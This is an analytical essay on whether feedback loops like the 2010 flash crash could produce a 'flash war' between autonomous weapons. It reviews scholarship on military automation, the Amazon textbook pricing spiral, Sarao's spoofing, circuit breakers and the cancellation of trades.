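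If Lindsay is right, the flash crash happened in one of the places where automation works best. A feedback loop between armed forces would need similar conditions, because each side's weapons must detect and respond quickly to the other's actions. If jamming, broken machines and bad data keep interrupting the loop, its gain may stay below 1 and the fighting would die out. Lindsay also says that fully autonomous robot armies may be impossible.

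But unreliable weapons are reassuring only if they fail by doing nothing. Software that fires at a glint of sunlight is also unreliable, and Parnas's complaint that nobody could rehearse the battle is close to what Altmann and Sauer say about swarms. Whether bad software makes a flash war more or less likely depends on whether it more often fails to fire or fires by mistake, and Lindsay's argument doesn't settle that.

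Lindsay also accepts that war always has some rules. Geography, shared infrastructure and common habits limit what both sides do, and automation can work where a problem is stable and well defined. So the parts of war to worry about are those most like a market. Leys cites the philosopher Robert Sparrow, who expects autonomous weapons to appear first in settings such as air combat and submarine hunting, where there are few civilians to hit by mistake. The machines of rival countries can also meet in these settings. If Lindsay is right, the danger is limited to a few settings, and Altmann and Sauer's two swarms could easily be in one of them.

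Armed forces have meanwhile automated some work that needs a lot of judgment. According to an article on The Forge, a website of Australia's defence department, an Israeli system called Lavender produced more than 37,000 potential targets in the first days of its use in Gaza, and people spent about 20 seconds checking each one. The article cites the journalist Yuval Abraham for an error rate of up to 10%. Lavender fits Lindsay's expectation that AI will do well where a government already watches a population closely. Its use also suggests that commanders don't always wait for a system to become reliable.

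### Caution, and what wears it down

Horowitz expects more care with nuclear weapons. Armed forces want their systems to work, he writes, and a system with large safety flaws doesn't work. They test new equipment strictly, and the difficulty of proving that AI will behave as intended is a major obstacle to its adoption in the American military. Leaders also dislike limiting their own choices in a crisis, and a weapon that launches by itself would limit them.

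American policy so far fits this. The Defense Department promised in 2022 to keep a person in the loop for every action critical to a president's decision to start or end the use of nuclear weapons. In 2016 Robin Rand, the general who commanded the Air Force's nuclear forces, said he expected the new B-21 bomber to have a crew and that he liked having "the man in the loop".

Horowitz's main idea is that the more confident a country is in its second strike, its ability to retaliate after a nuclear attack, the less reason it has to give up reliability for speed. If a warning system reports incoming missiles, a government whose submarines would survive can wait to find out whether the report is true, because it could still retaliate the next day. A government that expects to lose all its weapons within half an hour can't wait, so a system that decides faster looks attractive. High-frequency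 trading has no close parallel, because a firm that waits loses the trade however secure its finances are.

The same reasoning applies at least partly to the two swarms. A navy that could lose its forward drones and still defend itself has less reason to let them fire at the first sign of attack than a navy that depends on them.

However, some countries have less to be confident about. Horowitz calls Russia a large caveat to his argument. In 2018 Vladimir Putin described an underwater drone that would carry a massive nuclear warhead, although people disagree about whether it exists and how close it is to use. Horowitz thinks North Korea and perhaps Pakistan might find automation tempting if they felt vulnerable. Autocrats who distrust their own soldiers may also prefer machines that can't disobey or join a coup. Altmann and Sauer's loop needs automated forces on both sides, so one cautious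 country could be enough to prevent it, but only if it stayed cautious when faced with Work's question about how to compete with a less scrupulous rival.

The two camps overlap, since Horowitz had already studied the problem with two of the people who did most to spread the idea of a flash war. In *A Stable Nuclear Future*, Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green (2019) agreed that countries with insecure arsenals would accept riskier automation, and they doubted that cautious government bureaucracies would be among the first to use new kinds of AI for nuclear operations. But they also explained how competition works against caution. An airline can put safety first, while a nuclear force must always be ready to launch and must never launch by mistake. The political scientist Scott Sagan considers it effectively impossible to guarantee both.

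Testing may also help less than Horowitz hopes, for two reasons Leys gives. An adaptive weapon can easily beat a perfectly predictable one, so armed forces have a reason to keep some unpredictability. Each side also keeps replacing its systems, so lessons from an encounter between two old ones may not apply to their successors.

Even in careful armed forces, operators can trust a machine too much. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American crews operating Patriot air-defence missiles shot down two friendly aircraft. People made the final decision to fire both times, but they believed false signals from their automated radar systems. Horowitz and colleagues quote Army investigators who found a culture of "trusting the system without question". In experiments that Horowitz describes in his later article, people with a very reliable but imperfect automated aid did worse at a monitoring task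 than people with no aid. Some followed the aid's advice even when it contradicted other indicators that were always right.

Horowitz thinks this danger is greatest early on, when people are least cautious because they still believe that a new technology is better than it is. After some disappointments, they tend to trust it too little, and with experience their expectations come to match what it can do.

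All of this rests on very little evidence. Horowitz writes that the military use of AI is still too new for the evidence to show much, even tentatively, about its effect on the risk of nuclear war. Horowitz and colleagues knew of no accidental war in history, but this is weaker support for the sceptics than it seems. If there had been 50 serious false alarms and armed incidents, each with a 6% chance of leading to war (both numbers are made up), the chance of getting through all 50 without a war would still be nearly one in twenty. Most of the record also comes from a time when rival countries had no autonomous weapons that could fire on each other.

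### A shot is not yet a war

A trading firm gives its program permission to trade before the market opens, and the program's trades normally bind the firm. The flash crash consisted of such trades, so it could happen without anyone deciding to cause it. If an autonomous weapon shoots down an aircraft, war still depends on whether the two governments decide to retaliate, protest or accept an apology, and they may have hours or days to decide. Velez-Green drew a similar contrast in Defense One between Petrov, who used his common sense, and the trading programs, which interacted so quickly that they effectively "decided" what happened.

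Horowitz and colleagues distinguish accidental escalation, in which a state does something it didn't intend, perhaps because of a malfunction, from inadvertent escalation, in which it acts on purpose without knowing it is crossing the other side's red line. A drone's misfire would be accidental, but a government's decision to bomb the drone's base in response would be deliberate, even if the government had misread the misfire.

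A lot depends on how governments react when machines attack machines. In one of Leys's scenarios, an American fighter and four autonomous escorts are patrolling disputed airspace over the South China Sea. A Chinese drone flies dangerously close, and one of the escorts, too close to shoot, rams it. Each country accuses the other of recklessness and sends more drones, but nobody has died, so neither public demands revenge. As evidence, Leys cites two events from 2016. When Iran detained ten American sailors in January, there was an outcry in the United States, but when China seized an American underwater drone in December, the public hardly reacted.

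Leys concludes that autonomous weapons may make such crises "more likely but less dangerous". Whether that would lower the overall risk of war depends on how much each of the two changes. If there were ten crises a decade, each with a 1% chance of leading to war, the expected number of wars per decade would be 0.1. If autonomous weapons halved the danger of each crisis but tripled the number of crises, the expected number would rise to 0.15.

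A machine can also give leaders an excuse not to retaliate. Leys imagines a Russian air-defence system that shoots down a Turkish jet carrying politicians. Russia blames a malfunction, and nobody can check whether this is true. The United States is under pressure to attack because it is Turkey's ally, but it can treat the incident as an accident and look for a diplomatic solution. In Leys's words, "If there is no one to blame, there is no one to bomb." He adds that leaders might hold the weapon's owner responsible anyway and retaliate to protect their credibility. After the Vincennes shot down the Iranian airliner in 1988, the American government insisted that it was an accident, but Ayatollah Khomeini called it a "barbaric massacre" and urged Iranians to fight America. The two countries didn't go to war over it, though Iranian leaders still bring it up.

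Some better evidence on how people respond to losing drones comes from research by Erik Lin-Greenberg, described in the article on The Forge. He used wargames and surveys to compare military responses to the loss of a drone and the loss of a crewed aircraft, and the responses to losing a drone tended to be milder. But the article's overall argument is that drones and autonomous weapons make escalation more likely, partly because leaders take bigger risks when no pilot can die.

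In June 2019 Iran shot down a Global Hawk, a large American surveillance drone, near the Strait of Hormuz. President Trump ordered a strike, then cancelled it less than an hour before it was due, over concerns about escalation and proportionality. The United States instead launched cyberattacks on Iranian radar and missile sites. The Forge article treats this as a case of escalation, because Iran had apparently expected a milder response. It also illustrates the separate political decision, since Trump had time to change his mind.

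The events of February 2018 are more worrying for the sceptics. An armed Iranian drone flew into Israel from Syria, and Israel shot it down. Israel then attacked the airbase it had come from, Syrian missiles brought down an Israeli F-16 fighter, and Israel struck Syrian air defences and military positions near Damascus. The exchange continued until Russia intervened. The loss of one drone had led to attacks on crewed aircraft. Still, Israel's leaders chose to strike the airbase, which was the main escalating step. The episode is therefore evidence that drones can help start a fight, but weak evidence that machines would escalate it by themselves.

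All the drones in these real cases were also remotely controlled or followed preset instructions. Nobody has yet seen how leaders would respond if autonomous weapons started a large battle, in which ships and crews might be lost before anyone in the capital knew about it. Leaders might refuse to back down from such a battle even if they would never have chosen to start it.

Automation may also narrow leaders' options, Horowitz and colleagues warn, and another of Leys's scenarios shows how. An American drone mistakes a Chinese radar for a threat and attacks it. Both machines and their records are destroyed, so neither side can find out what went wrong, and the incident grows into a war. Before the fighting cuts its communications, the United States sends autonomous submersibles to sink any Chinese warship they meet. Two weeks later the two governments agree to a ceasefire, but one submersible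 can't receive the news and sinks a cruiser. American officials have to admit that they can't call the others back, and China walks out of the peace talks.

A government can already let a machine fire without letting it decide to go to war. The Phalanx, a gun on American warships, can shoot down incoming missiles by itself, as can the Aegis system. But the Phalanx is a last defence against missiles, and a missile it destroys can't shoot back. The escorts in Leys's scenario operate near armed machines that might respond, so a good record with the Phalanx would tell us little about the risk from the escorts.

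### The facts in dispute

Much of the disagreement comes down to four questions of fact:

- What caused the flash crashes? The article from the Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law by Brown and colleagues holds that "unexpected algorithmic behavior" made the 2010 crash worse. If programs reacting to one another did most of the damage, the crash is a strong warning about weapons that would do the same. If a nervous market and human choices did more, it is a weaker one.
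- What stopped them? If markets recovered mainly because exchanges could impose a halt, armed forces are in more danger, because nobody can impose one on them. If they recovered because people had time to check what was happening, governments might be able to do the same.
- How closely are opposing forces linked? A loop needs each side's machines to detect and answer the other's moves repeatedly, before people can step in. Trading programs do this all day, but rival weapons may rarely be close enough.
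- What can people reverse? After the 2010 crash the exchanges cancelled more than 20,000 trades. Nobody can bring back a dead crew, but a government can choose not to respond to the loss of a drone.

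## How far the crash was caused by algorithms reacting to one another

The crash of 2010 involved thousands of traders and programs, so a case with only two programs is a simpler place to start. In 2011 Michael Eisen, an evolutionary biologist at Berkeley, looked on Amazon for *The Making of a Fly*, a classic out-of-print textbook by Peter Lawrence. According to Gawker's *Why Amazon Charged $23,698,655.93 for a Genetics Textbook*, he found fifteen used copies, the cheapest at $35.54. Two sellers also offered new copies, one for $1,730,045.91 and the other for $2,198,177.95.

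Eisen kept watching and worked out the pattern, which he described in a blog post that Adweek quoted. Once a day a seller called profnath set its price at 0.9983 times that of a rival called bordeebook. Some hours later, bordeebook raised its price to 1.270589 times profnath's new one. Each daily round therefore multiplied both prices by about 1.268, an increase of almost 27%. Ten such rounds turn $2.2 million into $23.7 million. According to The Scholarly Kitchen's *Algorithmic Pricing on Amazon* (2011), the price peaked at $23,698,655.93 on 18 April, after which profnath noticed.

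Neither program had malfunctioned. Sellers often undercut a rival by a fraction of a percent. Charging 27% more than the only other seller is odder, but it could make sense for a seller who has no copy in stock and would have to buy the rival's copy to fill an order. Neither program could have driven the price up alone. If profnath had left its price at $40, bordeebook would have charged $50.82 and stayed there. If bordeebook had added 0.1% instead of 27%, each round of repricing would have multiplied both prices by slightly less than 1, and they would have slowly fallen.

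That product, 1.268, is the loop gain. Because it was above 1, the price would have kept growing until somebody stepped in or one of the programs reached a price limit.

The spiral was also slow. If it started near $35 and followed the same pattern throughout, it needed about 45 rounds, or more than six weeks, to pass $1.7 million. Two programs with the same rules and one round per second would have got there in under a minute. A loop with enough gain will grow at any speed, but people have less time to stop a fast one. The two booksellers had plenty of time, but apparently neither was checking the prices.

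### What a loop adds to a fall

In a market, the loop works on changes in the price. Suppose bad news lowers a price by 1%, and the people and programs that react to falling prices then sell enough to lower it by another 0.5%. That second fall sets off sales that lower it by 0.25%, and so on. The loop gain, *g*, is 0.5, and the falls add up to 2%. In general, a first shock of size *s* grows to

*s* + *gs* + *g*²*s* + … = *s* / (1 − *g*)

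as long as *g* is below 1. The part that comes from reactions is everything after the first term, and its share of the total is equal to *g*.

| Loop gain | Total fall after a 1% shock | Share due to reactions |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | none |
| 0.5 | 2% | 50% |
| 0.8 | 5% | 80% |
| 0.9 | 10% | 90% |
| 0.95 | 20% | 95% |
| 1 or more | no limit until something else stops it | |

The last few rows matter most for market safety. Raising the gain from 0 to 0.5 adds one percentage point to the fall, while raising it from 0.9 to 0.95 adds ten. A market can therefore seem stable for years and then become prone to much larger falls when traders start reacting slightly more strongly.

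The formula assumes that the gain stays the same from round to round. On 6 May 2010 it almost certainly didn't, because the standing offers to buy were disappearing. Selling pushes prices down further when there are fewer offers to buy, so a loop that would have died out that morning might have grown in the afternoon.

How far algorithms caused the crash therefore depends on how large the first shock was and how much of the rest of the crash came from programs rather than people.

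### What the fastest traders did

High-frequency traders were the most popular suspects. Andrei Kirilenko, Albert Kyle, Mehrdad Samadi and Tugkan Tuzun examined what they did in *The Flash Crash*, which has become the standard academic study. (It isn't fully independent of the official account. Kirilenko had worked at the CFTC, and the staff's report drew on an early version of the study.)

Kirilenko and colleagues had a record of every E-mini trade during the day sessions of 3 to 6 May, covering more than 15,000 accounts and identifying the account on each side. They looked for accounts that traded a lot but kept little of what they bought. An account qualified if it traded at least ten contracts on one of the first three days, its end-of-day position averaged no more than 5% of its trading, and its holdings varied little during the day. They classed the sixteen busiest as high-frequency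 traders and the others, about 190 on a typical day, as market makers. They used only data from the three days before the crash to sort these accounts, so behaviour during the crash couldn't affect the grouping.

They then compared, second by second, how each group's holdings changed with the price, and tested whether this pattern was different while the price was falling on 6 May. The pattern was different for the market makers but showed no significant overall difference for the high-frequency traders.

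The finding that trading programs didn't change their behaviour during the crash doesn't show that they played no part in it, though it is often read that way. The two bookselling programs on Amazon followed the same rules at $40 and at $23 million, and those rules drove the price up. A trading program can likewise behave as it does every day and still be part of a feedback loop, if the programs around it are reacting more strongly than usual or there are fewer buyers to absorb the sales.

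The test may also have missed a brief effect, because it covered the whole fall from 2:32 to 2:45:28 p.m., about 800 seconds. The fastest firms passed the same contracts back and forth for fifteen seconds, less than 2% of that time.

High-frequency traders also usually did less to steady prices than the word "intermediary" suggests. A traditional market maker slows a fall by buying when others sell. The slower market makers in the study did this, but the high-frequency traders tended to buy in the same seconds as the price rose and to sell as it fell. On the three ordinary days, they made about 34% of the sales that accepted a standing offer to buy. Their share was 55% for the last hundred contracts sold this way before the price dropped a step, and 15% for the first hundred after the drop. This fits what economists call quote sniping, in which a fast trader sees that the price is about to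 move and trades against slower traders' offers before they can withdraw them.

On 6 May the slower market makers kept the contracts they had bought until after the five-second halt, while the high-frequency traders had already sold about 2,000 of theirs. In a 2014 version of the study, Kirilenko and colleagues wrote that the high-frequency traders "did not cause the Flash Crash, but contributed to it".

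The high-frequency traders' small positions also count against the idea that they were the main cause. Even together with the market makers, who never held more than 1,500 contracts, they could have absorbed only a small part of the gap between investors' selling and buying during the fall. Kirilenko and colleagues put that gap at about 34,000 contracts. Most of the excess went to a mixed group they call opportunistic traders, many of whom were probably buying futures and selling shares at the same time.

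The evidence supports the claim that high-frequency trading made the crash worse, but not that it was the main cause.

### How much the big seller mattered

The other main suspected cause is the mutual fund's sale of 75,000 contracts. The day after the staff published their report, CME Group (2010), which runs the Chicago exchange, defended the fund's orders as legitimate and consistent with market practice. It said the fund made less than 5% of all sales during the three and a half minutes before the low. Other traders didn't know how much the fund planned to sell. CME Group had an interest in the matter, since the staff's account placed the start of the crash on its exchange, but it also had better data than almost anyone.

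Five years later, CME Group (2015) went further and said it had concluded, "along with regulators", that the futures market had not caused the crash. This is hard to reconcile with the staff's report, in which the triggering event is a sale of futures.

The 5% figure is accurate as far as anyone knows, but it is a share of all sales, including contracts that high-frequency traders passed to one another. Those sales did not reduce the total number of contracts that traders still had to get rid of. Counting only the traders who were selling to get out is more informative. By that count, the fund's 35,000 contracts made up more than 40% of the net selling between 2:32 and 2:45.

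The fund's 35,000 contracts are also close to the shortfall of 34,000 that Kirilenko and colleagues found. If the fund had not sold and everyone else had traded as they did, investors' buying and selling would have roughly balanced. Others would not have traded in exactly the same way, but the comparison still suggests that the fund played a far larger part in the crash than the 5% figure implies.

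The best argument for the fund is that the price rose after 2:45, once buyers had returned, even though the same program was selling more than twice as fast. Waddell & Reed made this point in its own defence, FOW reported, and said that trades of this size "normally are absorbed easily in the market".

I read this as evidence that the number of buyers mattered more than the pace of selling.

The rally doesn't show that the fund was entirely blameless, though, since buyers returned partly because its selling had helped make the contracts about 5% cheaper.

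Eric Aldrich, Joseph Grundfest and Gregory Laughlin came closer to the regulators' view in a 2016 draft also called *The Flash Crash*. They used the full order book at a resolution of a thousandth of a second, where earlier studies had mostly used completed trades. They found that the data fit the regulators' explanation of a nervous market combined with a large order that the fund sold in an unusually disruptive way. They also built a simulated market in which the chance of another flash crash depends on the ratio of fast traders who use up standing offers to slower, long-term investors. Because the risk in the simulation depends on the mix of traders, it doesn't support blaming only the fund or only the algorithms.

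Nautilus' *Why the Flash Crash Really Matters* calls the fund's order "large but basically unremarkable" and argues that the debate about the cause misses the point. "Unremarkable" goes too far, since sales of that size were rare and the fund had carried out an earlier one much more slowly. But the broader point is reasonable, because if one clumsy order on a bad afternoon could cause the crash, the market was already fragile.

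### When programs stopped reacting

Albert Menkveld of VU Amsterdam and Bart Yueshen of the business school INSEAD found that some programs seem to have stopped reacting just before the crash, which doesn't fit the explanation that programs reacted too much.

A large seller in Chicago normally reaches buyers in New York through arbitrageurs. If they stop, the seller has only the local buyers. Menkveld and Yueshen looked for signs of this by measuring how far prices for the same thing differed between trading venues, as Menkveld explains in *Prices Vibrate Before They Crash* (2017). They used a standard statistical method for monitoring industrial processes to flag abnormally large differences. The flags came seconds before the crash in the E-mini and SPY, and also in the 31 large shares that fell hardest. 3M's price on one exchange, BATS, began to stray from its price on the others just before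 it plunged.

Yueshen adds, in INSEAD Knowledge's *Warning Tremors Before a Flash Crash*, that the shares whose prices diverged first were also the first to crash. After the low, the E-mini recovered more slowly than SPY, and at the widest point the E-mini was for sale more than 1% below what buyers were offering for SPY. On an ordinary day, programs would trade on that gap for a riskless profit and close it almost at once. The fund was selling most of its contracts at the lower E-mini price. Menkveld and Yueshen, who had the fund's trading records, estimate that it lost between $98.6 million and $229.8 million this way, or roughly 2.4% to 5.6% of the value of the whole sale.

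This seems to contradict the staff's account, in which arbitrage carried the fall from futures into shares. Both can be true if arbitrageurs passed the selling on for several minutes and then pulled back, so that the remaining selling fell on whichever buyers were left in Chicago. But the evidence for this rests on timing. Menkveld and Yueshen's published article, *The Flash Crash*, describes it as "suggestive", and a third factor, such as fear or overloaded computers, could have both widened the price gaps and started the crash.

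Overloaded computers may have contributed to the crash. Aldrich and colleagues found that reports of SPY trades on the public data feed began arriving later and later at about the same time as the crash began. When the delay reached 90 seconds, the feed began to label the trades as late, and prices started to recover immediately afterwards. Traders who relied on that feed may have been looking at old prices without knowing it, and may sensibly have stopped trading until the confusion cleared. Or the delay may simply have been a result of the rush of trading. Aldrich and colleagues describe the finding as preliminary and don't choose between the two explanations.

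Altmann and Sauer's two swarms destroy each other because each reacts to what the other does. If Menkveld and Yueshen are right, part of the damage in 2010 came instead from programs that withdrew when their data became unreliable. This difference matters for the comparison with war, because withdrawing under those conditions would be a safety feature in a drone.

### A dispute over warning signs

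Market makers have good reason to withdraw when too many orders come from people who know more than they do, because they lose money if they buy shares from someone who has just learned bad news. Economists call orders from better-informed traders toxic. In Innovations Report's *Stock Market ‘Flash’ Crashes Now Can be Predicted, Thanks to Cornell Metric*, the Cornell economist David Easley explained the idea, and his colleague Maureen O'Hara said that orders had been growing more and more unbalanced all morning on 6 May.

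Easley, López de Prado and O'Hara argue in *The Microstructure of the 'Flash Crash'* (2011) that the crash might not have happened if the firms providing liquidity had stayed in the market. They reported that their measure of toxic order flow, VPIN, had been rising for hours and even days beforehand. They proposed a futures contract linked to VPIN, so that market makers could insure themselves against toxic orders instead of leaving.

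VPIN divides the day's trading into slices of equal volume, 40,000 contracts each in the main version, and estimates how one-sided the trading in each slice was. It classifies trades one minute at a time, counting all of a minute's trading as buying if the price rose and as selling if it fell.

Torben Andersen and Oleg Bondarenko thought this method was flawed. In a busy minute, people trade many contracts in both directions, but VPIN counts them all as buys or all as sells, so it rises when trading is heavy, whether or not the trading is one-sided. Between 2:40 and 2:45 p.m. on 6 May, an average minute contained nearly 50,000 contracts, more than a whole slice. A slice could therefore count as completely one-sided even if buyers and sellers had been evenly matched.

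Andersen and Bondarenko (2011), in *VPIN and the Flash Crash*, rebuilt the VPIN measure from the exchange's records. It climbed from below 0.40 early on 6 May to about 0.53 just before the crash, and set its record only after the crash was over. It had been higher than 0.53 on 26 earlier days since January 2008, or about once a month, without a crash, so that level wasn't much of a warning.

Easley, López de Prado and O'Hara (2012) rejected all of this criticism in *VPIN and the Flash Crash*, writing that their critics had attacked "a methodology we do not advocate". The disagreement is mostly about whether anyone could have predicted the crash. It has less bearing on whether market makers made the crash worse by withdrawing. The near-empty order book is better evidence of that than VPIN is.

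### The trader in Hounslow

In April 2015, almost five years after the crash, British police arrested Navinder Sarao at the request of American authorities. He traded E-minis on his own account, partly from his home in Hounslow, west London. Many people now believe that he caused the crash. DW's *'Flash crash' trader pleads guilty in US* (2016), for example, reports that his spoofing "triggered" it.

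The factual part of the U.S. Department of Justice's *Plea Agreement* (2016) describes how one of Sarao's programs placed a block of usually five large sell orders, each at a different price and all at least two steps above the best offer. When the market moved, the program moved the orders with it, typically within half a second, so that they stayed at the same distance and were unlikely to be accepted. Other traders saw what looked like a lot of people waiting to sell and lowered their own prices. Sarao could then buy cheaply and cancel the fake orders. He switched this program on about 3,650 times over the years and made at least $12.9 million from his various spoofing methods.

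On 6 May 2010 he used the program about fourteen times. While it was running, its orders made up on average more than 20% of all the sell orders in the book.

Sarao's plea agreement contains no claim that his trading caused the crash. He pleaded guilty to wire fraud for the scheme as a whole, and to one count of spoofing for orders he placed on 10 March 2014. In the parallel civil case, the regulator announced that he admitted to successfully manipulating the price of the E-mini on at least twelve days, including the day of the crash. The settlement was for more than $38 million (CFTC 2016).

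The government had gone further when it first charged Sarao in 2015, alleging, as Aldrich and colleagues describe it, that his spoofing had materially contributed to the crash. He later admitted the allegations in the civil complaint as part of the settlement. But a defendant who wants to settle has little reason to dispute what caused the crash, so his admission is much better evidence of what he did than of what effect it had.

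Aldrich and colleagues confirmed that sell orders had piled up in the hour before the crash, well away from the current price, as one would expect from Sarao's program. But they found that such distant orders usually have little or no relationship to later prices. They conclude that it is "highly unlikely" that Sarao could have caused the crash, and that he couldn't have foreseen it in any case. They leave open the possibility, which nobody could now disprove, that some trading programs were monitoring the distant part of the order book and left the market because of the fake orders.

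Sarao's case is useful for thinking about weapons even if he had little effect on the crash, because his method depended entirely on other traders, many of them programs, reacting predictably to what they saw. In Altmann and Sauer's example, the false signal is an accidental glint of sunlight, but a third party who wanted two countries to fight could also create a false signal on purpose.

### Crashes without fast computers

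A similar crash happened before trading algorithms existed, which suggests that they are not necessary for this kind of crash. On 28 May 1962 the Dow fell by 5.7%, about as much as in the plunge of 2010, and by 31 May it had regained the whole loss. People made all the trades, by telephone and on the floor of the exchange, and the fall and recovery took days instead of minutes.

On 19 October 1987 the Dow fell by 22.6%, far more than at any point in 2010. Many large investors were using portfolio insurance, a strategy of selling futures as prices fall in order to limit losses. Computers calculated how much to sell, and people usually carried out the trades. Each round of sales lowered prices, which led to more sales, in a feedback loop that depended partly on people. How much this loop contributed to the crash is still disputed, because share prices also collapsed in countries where few investors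 used the strategy.

Laly and Petitjean group the 1987 crash with those of 1907 and 1929 as "slow motion crashes", which could unfold over a full day of trading, and contrast them with the flash crash of 2010. They link the change in speed to faster communications. The older crashes show that feedback loops among frightened people can be at least as strong as loops among programs. Automation mainly shortens the time people have to intervene.

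High-speed trading doesn't always produce a crash. Aldrich and colleagues compared 6 May 2010 with 9 August 2011, when the Chicago exchange handled more electronic messages than on any previous day. Investors were nervous on both days, and the price of the E-mini followed a similar path through the same hour of the afternoon, but in 2011 it did not suddenly plunge.

A trading program can fail without setting off a feedback loop with other programs, as happened at the American firm Knight Capital on 1 August 2012. Knight had installed new software on its servers but missed one, and old code on that server began sending unwanted orders. According to the SEC, Knight's system sent more than 4 million orders in about 45 minutes while trying to fill just 212 customer orders, and the firm lost more than $460 million. Prices in many shares moved sharply, but the market as a whole didn't crash. Other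 firms' programs made money by trading against Knight's, which pushed prices back towards normal and helped to contain the error.

Knight is therefore the opposite case from the two booksellers, whose programs worked as intended but together produced an absurd result. Testing each bookseller's program separately would have found nothing wrong. The equivalent of Knight in war is a single weapon that fires at the wrong target, a dangerous but ordinary malfunction that better testing by one side could prevent.

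### How much of the fall was reaction

The E-mini fell by slightly more than 5% between 2:41 and its low. If the fund's sales and the day's bad news alone would have lowered the price by 1%, the loop gain was about 0.8, and reactions accounted for four-fifths of the fall. If they would have lowered it by 3%, the gain was about 0.4, and reactions accounted for less than half. Nobody knows which is closer to the truth because, as Aldrich and colleagues note, researchers can't rerun the afternoon and don't have the instructions the programs were following.

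The E-mini was back near its earlier level by 3:08 p.m., so most of the fall was temporary. This doesn't establish that algorithms reacting to one another caused the fall, because a large sale in a thin market also lowers prices temporarily without such reactions.

Even the part of the crash caused by reactions wasn't entirely algorithmic. The market makers' systems paused automatically, but people decided when to restart them. Small investors had chosen where to set their stop-loss orders, and somebody at the fund had chosen a program with no limit on price. Brown and colleagues' claim that unexpected behaviour by algorithms made the crash worse is therefore fair. The evidence doesn't support the stronger claim that algorithms reacting to one another caused the crash by themselves, because investors were already selling heavily that afternoon, and the programs made those sales do far more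 damage.

That is a weaker precedent for Altmann and Sauer's scenario, which begins with a glint of light rather than an attack. A closer precedent came in April 2013, when hackers took over the Associated Press's Twitter account and posted a false report of explosions at the White House. Share prices plunged within moments and recovered within minutes once people learned that the report was false.

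## How markets stop and reverse a crash, and when the safeguards fail

Scharre and others who warn of a flash war are right that markets have circuit breakers and battlefields don't, but they overstate what a circuit breaker does. It only pauses trading. Prices recover because buyers return, and people who sold at the bottom get their shares back only if the exchanges later cancel the trades. A halt, a recovery and the cancellation of trades can each happen without the others. In April 2013, for example, share prices recovered without a market-wide halt after a false report of explosions at the White House.

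### Why anyone buys during a crash

A share is a claim on part of a company's future profits. If an investor thought a share was worth $60 at 2:40 p.m. on 6 May 2010, and nothing happened to the company in the next seven minutes, $38 was a bargain.

Exchange-traded funds show how little the underlying values had changed. Schapiro (2010), in *Examining the Causes and Lessons of the May 6th Market Plunge*, told the Senate that shares in more than a quarter of these funds lost over half their price that afternoon. Yet the companies that ran the funds noticed nothing unusual when they valued the funds' holdings at the end of the day.

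A falling price therefore causes two reactions. Some traders sell because the price is falling, and others buy because it is low. Suppose that each 1% fall causes enough selling to lower the price by another 1.2%. The loop gain is above 1, and after ten rounds the original 1% has grown to about 26%. Now add bargain hunters, whose buying after each 1% fall raises the price by 0.5%. The gain drops to 0.7 and the whole fall ends at about 3.3%. (All these numbers are made up.)

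Bargain hunters, however, are usually slower than stop-loss orders. A stop-loss order is triggered as soon as the price reaches its level, while a fund manager has to notice the fall, look for news and decide what the share is worth. If each round of selling takes a second and the bargain hunters need a minute, sixty rounds happen before they start buying.

Bargain hunters also need a reason to think the price is wrong and that they haven't just missed the news. And they have to expect the exchange to let them keep what they buy.

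### What a pause does

A pause interrupts the selling and gives slower buyers time to act. FIA, the futures industry's trade association, explains that new buy orders could arrive during the five-second halt in the E-mini and meet the waiting stop-loss orders when trading resumed.

The trading pause didn't refill the order book. CFTC staff found that the number of offers near the current price stayed much lower than before. The price rose anyway, perhaps partly because buying, like selling, moves the price more when the book is thin.

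Programs probably sent most of the orders that arrived during the five-second pause, since a person can barely read a headline in that time. Nobody can be sure that the E-mini would have kept falling without the pause. CFTC and SEC staff noted that the same mechanism had paused the contract several times in the previous few years, including during the financial crisis in the autumn of 2008.

The New York Stock Exchange (NYSE) had its own pause, which switched a share from automatic trading to a manual auction when its price moved far enough. A market maker with special duties then looked for more buyers. But the other exchanges kept trading the share automatically. Schapiro told the Senate that people disagreed about the effect. Some thought sellers had sent their orders to the faster exchanges, so the market as a whole lost buyers. Others thought the slowdown had attracted new buyers who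 absorbed some of the selling.

### Sixty per cent from the price at 2:40

As the markets closed on 6 May, stock exchange officials agreed on the rule used to cancel more than 20,000 trades. It covered trades made between 2:40 and 3:00 p.m. at prices at least 60% above or below the security's last price at or before 2:40. Schapiro (2010), in *Testimony Concerning the Severe Market Disruption on May 6, 2010*, gave the House of Representatives an early count of 286 affected securities, which she had raised to 326 by the time she spoke to the Senate nine days later. About 70% of the affected securities were exchange-traded funds.

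For a share that stood at $40 at 2:40, the cutoff for cancelling trades was $16. An investor whose stop-loss order sold at $15.90 got the shares back, but one whose order sold at $16.10 didn't, even if the price was back near $40 a few minutes later.

The 60% line can be criticized as arbitrary, because the exchanges chose it after the event and nothing about the afternoon made it a better choice than 40% or 80%. Schapiro acknowledged that the exchanges set such lines case by case and that the choice could affect people "in profound and varying ways". Trades more than 10% away from the 2:40 price were under 2% of the total, but that could still be almost 40 million shares, and anyone who had sold at 20, 30 or 50% below that price had no remedy.

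Cancelling trades also hurt some of the buyers who had helped end the crash. Suppose a trader bought the $40 share at $15 and sold it two minutes later at $30. The exchanges cancelled the purchase, which was more than 60% away from $40, but let the sale stand. The trader then had to buy a share at about $40 to deliver on the sale, so a $15 profit became a loss of about $10. Market makers had worried about this when they stopped trading. Schapiro said that people who bought during the fall had accepted the risk of a much worse collapse, and that cancelling their trades denied them the reward.

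The staff warned in their final report, quoted in Benzinga's *SEC Report Lessons Learned from the Flash Crash*, that uncertainty about cancellations can affect traders' "willingness to provide liquidity". A buyer whose bargain purchase was cancelled in one crash may therefore stay out of the next.

There was still a good case for cancelling the one-cent trades, because the market makers on the other side had posted stub quotes without ever meaning to buy and had done nothing to steady the market. But a cancellation threshold of 90% would have covered those trades too.

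### Why Knight Capital had to pay

Regulators and exchanges then set thresholds in advance for cancelling trades. If a circuit breaker paused trading in a stock, the exchanges would cancel trades that were at least a set percentage away from the price that had triggered the pause. According to Financial Planning's *Schapiro*, the threshold was 10% for stocks priced at $25 or less, 5% for those up to $50 and 3% for more expensive ones. If a mistake affected twenty or more stocks at once, the threshold was 30% from the reference price.

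Knight Capital's faulty software tested these rules in August 2012. The NYSE identified irregular trading in 140 shares but cancelled trades in only six of them, according to City A.M.'s *Technical glitch forces NYSE to cancel trades*. One of the six was Wizzard Software, a tiny company whose share price rose from $3.50 to $14.76. Mondo Visione's *Knight Capital Trading Malfunction Spooks Trading on New York Stock Exchange* reports that the exchange cancelled trades in its shares at $4.68 or more, about a third above the previous day's close.

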